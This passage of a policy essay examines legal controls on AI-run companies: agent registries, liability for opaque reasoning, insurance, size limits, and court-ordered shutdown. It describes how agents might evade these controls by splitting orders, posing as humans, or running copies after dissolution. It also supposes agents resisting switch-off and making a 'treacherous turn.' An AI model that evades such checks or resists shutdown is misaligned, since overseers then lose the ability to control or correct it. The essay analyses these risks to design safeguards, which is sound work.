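3. The software compares the order with the agent's limits. Rotors are drone parts, the price is below $10,000, and the permission hasn't expired.
4. The supplier accepts the order, and Ana's company owes $8,400. If it doesn't pay, the supplier can sue it, and the registry shows that Ana is the owner.

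*How to Count AIs* estimates that the online check would take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. A $12,000 order for rotors and a loan application would both fail the check. But 50 orders of $9,000 with different suppliers would all pass and leave the company owing $450,000, so the registry would also need to keep a running total. A thief who stole the agent's key could place valid orders until the manager cancelled the key.

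*How to Count AIs* argues that a voluntary registry wouldn't be enough. Some businesses would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with, especially if they sold something illegal. And someone hit by an AI-run drone has no chance to check its registration first. So the proposal would eventually require AI agents to do public-facing business through registered A-corps, and require other businesses to verify them. A business that didn't check could share liability with the A-corp, and an agent without valid registration could lose access to banks. A lighter version would cover only high-risk activities such as finance, healthcare and driving.

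These duties would make it hard for a company without a human owner to trade, which would break the strong form of the second link. Ana also couldn't quietly abandon her company, because a change of ownership would take effect only once it appeared in the public record, as with land in many places.

The main weakness is that an agent could pretend to be a person, because people buying things for themselves would face no new checks. On RentAHuman, nearly every listing posted through software described the employer as human. Tax Justice Network suggests that company registries could use tests like the ones websites use to keep out bots, but says AI may learn to pass them. Asking everyone for stronger proof of identity would help, but people would lose some privacy.

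### Evidence and liability

Courts may also need to know why an agent did something. Hoel and Aguirre would ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and would make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. A ban would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad.

Extra liability for unreadable reasoning gives developers a financial reason to keep their AI agents' reasoning readable. Suppose unreadable reasoning saves a developer $10 million a year, and its agents cause $40 million of harm a year. If courts made the developer pay for 10% of the harm when the reasoning was readable and 50% when it wasn't, unreadable reasoning would cost it an extra $16 million a year, which is more than the $10 million it saves.

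California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, already stops defendants from blaming the AI alone. If Ana's drone hit a truck in California, this rule would apply to the model's developer, any firm that had adapted the model for drones, and Ana's company.

The truck's owner would still have to prove his case, and each defendant could argue that it had taken reasonable care or that one of the others was to blame. AB 316 therefore helps most when the company using the AI has little money but somebody else was careless and can pay. It makes harm more expensive, which removes one unfair way for AI-run companies to grow, but it doesn't break any of the five links by itself.

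Minimum capital would help if owners couldn't avoid it by splitting a business, which is the problem Zucca identified. Compulsory insurance for each drone would be harder to avoid, because the total cover would depend on the number of drones, however many companies owned them. If each drone has a 1% chance per year of causing a $200,000 accident, the insurer needs about $2,000 a year per drone to cover expected claims. If an AI manager skipped safety inspections and doubled the risk, the insurer would need $4,000.

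An insurer that noticed the missed inspections could raise the premium or refuse to insure the drone, which would then have to stay on the ground. The insurer would have a reason to watch the company even if the owner never did. Insurance works less well when one defect could affect every drone at once. The law would need to make developers hold money in reserve for such a disaster, or the government would have to pay.

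*How to Count AIs* would keep limited liability for A-corp owners, partly to encourage people to use the new form. But it would support making owners pay more, or even ending limited liability for A-corps altogether, if experience showed this was necessary.

### Limits on size and sector

Voters could also limit what AI-run companies do. *How to Count AIs* suggests that voters might keep AI out of critical sectors, or let A-corps grow only if they had a good record. They could require developers to train models in different ways, so that AI managers didn't all have the same goals. That might also make a single defect less likely to affect thousands of companies.

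A size limit would act directly on the third link, in which AI-run companies gain a growing share of the economy. Suppose a new A-corp could hold at most $1 million in assets, and the limit doubled after each year without a serious violation. The limit would take at least ten years to reach about $1 billion, and regulators could study the company's records from those years.

An owner could get around this limit by forming 1,000 A-corps with $1 million each, unless the law counted them together. An A-corp's good record wouldn't rule out a treacherous turn later. Companies in countries without the limit could also grow faster and take customers from companies bound by it.

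### Does dissolving a company stop its software?

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* points out that dissolution is an off-switch for a company, but dissolution doesn't turn off the company's software. If a court dissolved Ana's company, the agent would lose the legal right to use the company's money and contracts. It would keep running until somebody turned off its computers or stopped paying for them. A copy of the agent on another computer could be managing a different company the same day.

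The paper proposes a reversible switch for AI systems with human-like rights. The switch would stop the software itself and be paired with periodic or continual safety reviews, perhaps by a trusted AI system. AI-run companies need such a switch too, whether or not their software has any rights.

To stop an AI-run company completely, a court would probably have to order banks to freeze its money and order the firms running its software to suspend every copy and keep one as evidence. If A-corps existed, the court could also have the registry cancel the company's keys. Any supplier that checked the registry would then refuse to sell to the agent, even if a copy was still running. The agent could still trade with people who didn't check, or use another company's keys.

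The agent might also resist being switched off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that it may be easier to switch off a system that has rights and cooperates than one that has no rights and resists. A reversible switch would presumably help too, because a system that expects to be restarted has less reason to resist.

Governments must also be willing to use the switch. If an AI-run company supplied a city's electricity, turning it off could do more harm than whatever the company had done wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required the largest banks to plan how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A similar rule could require large AI-run companies to keep human managers, or an AI system from a different developer, ready to take over within a day. This would help break the fifth link, because officials could remove an AI manager without losing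 the service it ran. The company would have to practise the handover regularly, or the replacements might not know how to do the job.

### Companies from abroad

A state could require human control of companies formed there, but the internal affairs doctrine would normally leave the organisation of other companies to the places where they were formed. Hoel and Aguirre say they haven't worked out how far a jurisdiction could restrict companies from elsewhere. They suggest that new Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards could cut M-corps off from banks.

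FATF can't pass laws, but it publicly lists countries whose controls are weak, and banks are more cautious about customers from those countries. In March 2022, it strengthened its standard on identifying companies' beneficial owners, according to an Isle of Man Government consultation on its company registry. The Marshall Islands would have to weigh the fees from M-corps against the risk of being put on FATF's list.

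FATF's current rules don't quite fit an AI-run company. If a bank can't find anyone who owns or controls a customer, it is supposed to record the name of the senior manager, but an M-corp's senior manager is software. FATF could tell banks to refuse any company for which they can't name a human. That would do much more harm to a business that needs a bank account than to one that deals only in cryptocurrency. The United States would be in a weak position to demand strict rules from other countries, because in 2025 it exempted its own companies from reporting their owners.

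Governments can also refuse to recognise foreign companies. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the US Supreme Court held that a company from one state could make contracts in another unless the second state prohibited it. Refusing recognition completely could hurt victims, because the truck's owner can't sue a company that doesn't exist in law. Most US states have a better rule, under which companies from elsewhere that fail to register can't sue in the state's courts, but other people can still sue them. If governments applied this rule to M-corps, an M-corp would have no way to collect an unpaid bill, so it would probably have to demand payment in advance.

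The long-term goal in *How to Count AIs* is for countries to recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, much as the Basel Accords set common standards for banks. Until then, the paper proposes that large countries act alone by controlling access to their markets and computing power. A company with no human in control could still register in the Marshall Islands, but it would lose its American customers and the use of American data centres. This would put strong pressure on small countries, but it would work much less well if a country with its own large market and data centres welcomed the companies that others had refused.
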